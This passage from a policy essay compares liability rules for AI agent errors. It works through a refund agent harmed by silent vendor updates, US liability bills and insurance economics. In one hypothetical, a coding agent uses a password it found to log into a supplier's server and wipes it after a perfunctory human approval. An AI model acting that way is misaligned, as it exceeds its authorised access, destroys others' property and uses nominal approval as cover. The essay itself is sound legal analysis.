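On this view, each party is responsible for the steps it controls, and the vendor is responsible for whatever only the vendor can change. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written much of this into a model bill that US states could adopt. The bill treats the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable) as its manufacturer unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable to the victim, with each one's final share based on its actual contribution. The bill would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. In its findings, the institute connects liability with the ability to test and safeguard the underlying model.

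The economic case comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose that 1,000 retailers use agents built on the same model, which the vendor changes once a month. If the vendor announces nothing, each retailer has to rerun its labelled cases every working day to be safe, which at €10 a run costs the group €2.2 million a year. If the vendor announces each change, each retailer needs only 12 runs a year, and the group's cost falls to €120,000. Even if the vendor spent €1,000 on every notice, the total would be only €132,000. The vendor is therefore by far the cheapest source of information about deliberate changes. The retailer is better placed to find out how a change affects refunds, and it may be the first to notice an accidental change.

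Two proposals in Congress divide liability between developers and deployers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that developers would be liable for defective designs and missing warnings, and deployers for unauthorised modifications or deliberate misuse. A deployer could ask to leave the case if the victim could sue a solvent developer, unless the deployer was independently liable. The bill text from the Senate Judiciary Committee counts anyone who operates a system for commercial use as a deployer, which includes the retailer, but approving a bad proposal is neither a modification nor deliberate misuse.

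Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 is more relevant to refunds because it covers financial harm. It would make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

Control is hard to prove, however, because the vendor has the records and the companies will disagree about how many errors a reasonable clerk should catch. Under joint liability, the victim at least doesn't have to resolve that dispute. But hiring experts and suing will seldom be worth it for a retailer that has lost €4,320. For losses of that size, a fixed payment for every undisclosed change would probably help more than a careful division of fault.

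### Developers are strictly liable and carry insurance

Strict liability means paying for harm even if nobody was careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil, a leading advocate of this rule for AI, argued in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) that the creators of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harms those models cause. He has also supported compulsory insurance.

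A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would impose strict liability on frontier developers, but only for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the "absence of human control", so an employee's approval of the agent's action would not shield the developer. According to the Institute's summary, the bill exempts deployers, integrators and end users from the new liability, though ordinary negligence law would still apply to them. Victims could sue within six years of discovering the injury, which matters when an unannounced model change caused it.

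Strict liability spares victims from having to reconstruct what happened on the vendor's servers. A developer that expects to pay for every harm also has a reason to take precautions that no court would think to require, such as delaying a release that passed its tests but worried its engineers.

Insurance ensures that there is money to pay claims. US nuclear law, for example, requires each reactor operator to buy private cover and all operators to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that cover. An insurer can also charge careful vendors less if it can tell which ones are careful.

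Silent updates are awkward to insure because they affect many customers at once. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing €4,320 to a bad update. The expected cost is €432,000 a year. If the losses were independent, roughly 100 customers would claim each year, and the insurer could plan for that. If one update hits every customer, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €43.2 million in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves and will charge for them. Some insurers are already cautious, and since January 2026 standard policy wording has allowed US insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

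Critics say that strict liability punishes the wrong company. In *The Wrong Fix*, an attack on New York's RAISE Act, the Alliance for the Future objects to making developers answer for harms they "did not cause and could not control", and compares this to blaming Ford whenever a criminal misuses one of its cars. Limiting the rule to catastrophes, as the model bill does, partly answers this objection, because a developer can be expected to consider a few very serious dangers even if it cannot foresee every use. The comparison with Ford is also weak for hosted models, because Ford does not usually alter a car after selling it, whereas a vendor keeps control of its model for as long as it hosts it.

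The objection is much stronger for ordinary mistakes. A vendor that paid for every wrong refund would be insuring businesses whose refund limits and approval queues it did not set, and the retailer would have less reason to watch its agent. A court could reduce the retailer's damages if the retailer was careless, but then the parties would have to argue about fault, which strict liability was supposed to avoid.

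### Dropping an approver who cannot really review

Some would abolish the approver's role where the approver has no real chance of finding errors, and put the duty on whoever gave the agent its authority. Baum and colleagues come closest to this. They want the person in charge to write the agent's limits beforehand and review its work afterwards. Htin would keep the reviewer but make the deployer liable if nobody could carry out the review.

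Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies leading AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that agents' speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Painter was asking for more disclosure, not an end to human approval, but his testimony supports the view that many approvals are nominal. A nominal approver reassures managers and customers without protecting them, and is the obvious person to blame if something goes wrong.

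But a mediocre reviewer may still be worth having. Without the refund clerk, all 12 wrong refunds a day would go out after the update, instead of 4.8. The manager also wouldn't see the jump in rejections, which is the easiest way to tell that something has changed. And in some work the law requires human oversight, so a lender that removed its reviewers might break the AI Act or the GDPR.

People who want to drop nominal review can accept most of this, because a clerk who catches 60% of errors is not a nominal reviewer. They need a way to tell nominal review from effective review, and a better safeguard to replace the clerk. For refunds, that could be a spending limit, a filter that sends only doubtful cases to a person, or a message telling the customer which card will receive the money. The customer would notice a wrong card more reliably than a clerk who sees only a surname.

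### What the two newest US bills would do to an approved action

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals only with hacking, on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the main federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop operators or developers.

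The bill would not affect a misdirected refund, but it could matter if a coding agent asked permission to log in to a supplier's server with a password it had found, a tired employee approved, and the agent then wiped the server. If "knowingly" applies only to running the agent, the employer could be liable whether or not the employee understood the request. If prosecutors must show that somebody knew what the agent might do, the approval log would be their best evidence. Hawley's account favours the second reading. Before the bill appeared, he said that users would be criminally liable if they knowingly deployed an agent and allowed it to commit crimes, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His statement leaves unclear whether "users" means the company or the employee who approved the command.

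If the vendor updated the model without notice, the employer could say that it had agreed to run a less dangerous agent. The vendor would find it harder to claim ignorance, since a company that changes a model has reason to find out what the new version can do.

The SAFE AI Act is broader. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

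How this clause applies to an approved action depends largely on whose intention counts. If it is the developer's, a person's approval makes no difference. If it is the approver's, a developer could argue that the approval turned an unintended action into an intended one. That argument would be weak for the coat refund, because the clerk meant to pay the customer who had returned the coat. It would be stronger if the screen had clearly shown who would be paid. There is also some doubt whether paying the wrong person is an action "against" the right one. The clause would give victims a new claim, whereas California's AB 316 only removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

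Neither bill is law. The Hawley–Murphy bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have released only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and has encouraged it to police itself. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

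### The refund agent under each proposal

About €288 of the retailer's €4,320 loss arose in the first two days, before a manager counting rejections would probably have noticed the update. If responsibility follows control, the vendor should bear that €288 alone. Either company could have prevented the other €4,032, the vendor by testing or giving notice and the retailer by counting rejections. If a court split the €4,032 equally, the vendor would pay €2,304 in total and the retailer €2,016.

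The row on strict liability assumes a law that covers ordinary financial losses, which the model bill does not.

| Proposal | Who pays the customer | Who can recover from whom | Who gains a reason to prevent the next error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer answers for everything | The retailer | The retailer from the integrator, and the integrator from the vendor, as far as their contracts allow | The retailer |
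| A named person owns the workflow | The retailer | The same; the retailer can also discipline the head of refunds | The head of refunds |
| Responsibility follows control | The retailer first; the vendor if the retailer cannot pay | The retailer recovers about €2,304 from the vendor | The vendor and the retailer |
| Strict developer liability with insurance | The retailer or the vendor | The retailer recovers up to €4,320 from the vendor or its insurer | The vendor and its insurer; the retailer has less reason than before |
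| No nominal approver | The retailer | As far as contracts allow; nobody can blame a clerk | The manager who set the agent's limits |

The customer's position is nearly the same under all five rules unless the retailer goes bankrupt. The choice of rule affects the vendor more. Three of the five give it no additional reason to announce its next update.

Dividing the loss by control seems fairest for this retailer, which could also name an owner. Strict liability makes more sense for the patient who received ten times the right dose, because the patient had no contract with the vendor and no way to monitor its model.

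### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better data would settle some of these disputes. Hawley predicts that companies facing liability would train their agents more carefully. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicts that Hawley's earlier bills would set back American AI and the economy. Both could be right, and the size of each effect is an empirical question.

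Whether review works is also a question of fact, and the answer can change when the vendor updates the model. If the clerk costs €150 a day, catching every ordinary €40 error would not have covered that cost before the update, when there were three a day. After the update there are 12 a day, and the clerk covers the cost by catching more than 31% of them. A clerk who catches 60% is well above that threshold, while one who does no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment falls below it. Since the retailer does not know when an update will come, it pays the clerk partly for protection against a week with many more errors.

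Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. If a vendor tested an update thoroughly and it still injured someone, a negligence rule would leave the victim with the loss, while strict liability would spread it across the vendor's customers through higher prices. The choice between the two rules depends on how much other people should pay to compensate the victim.

Fairness to the approver is a similar matter. If threatening clerks with dismissal raised their catch rate from 60% to 70%, it would stop 1.2 more wrong refunds a day after the update and save €48. Someone who cared only about reducing losses would favour the threat, but someone who thinks people should answer only for what they could reasonably have caught would reject it, even if the saving were ten times as large.
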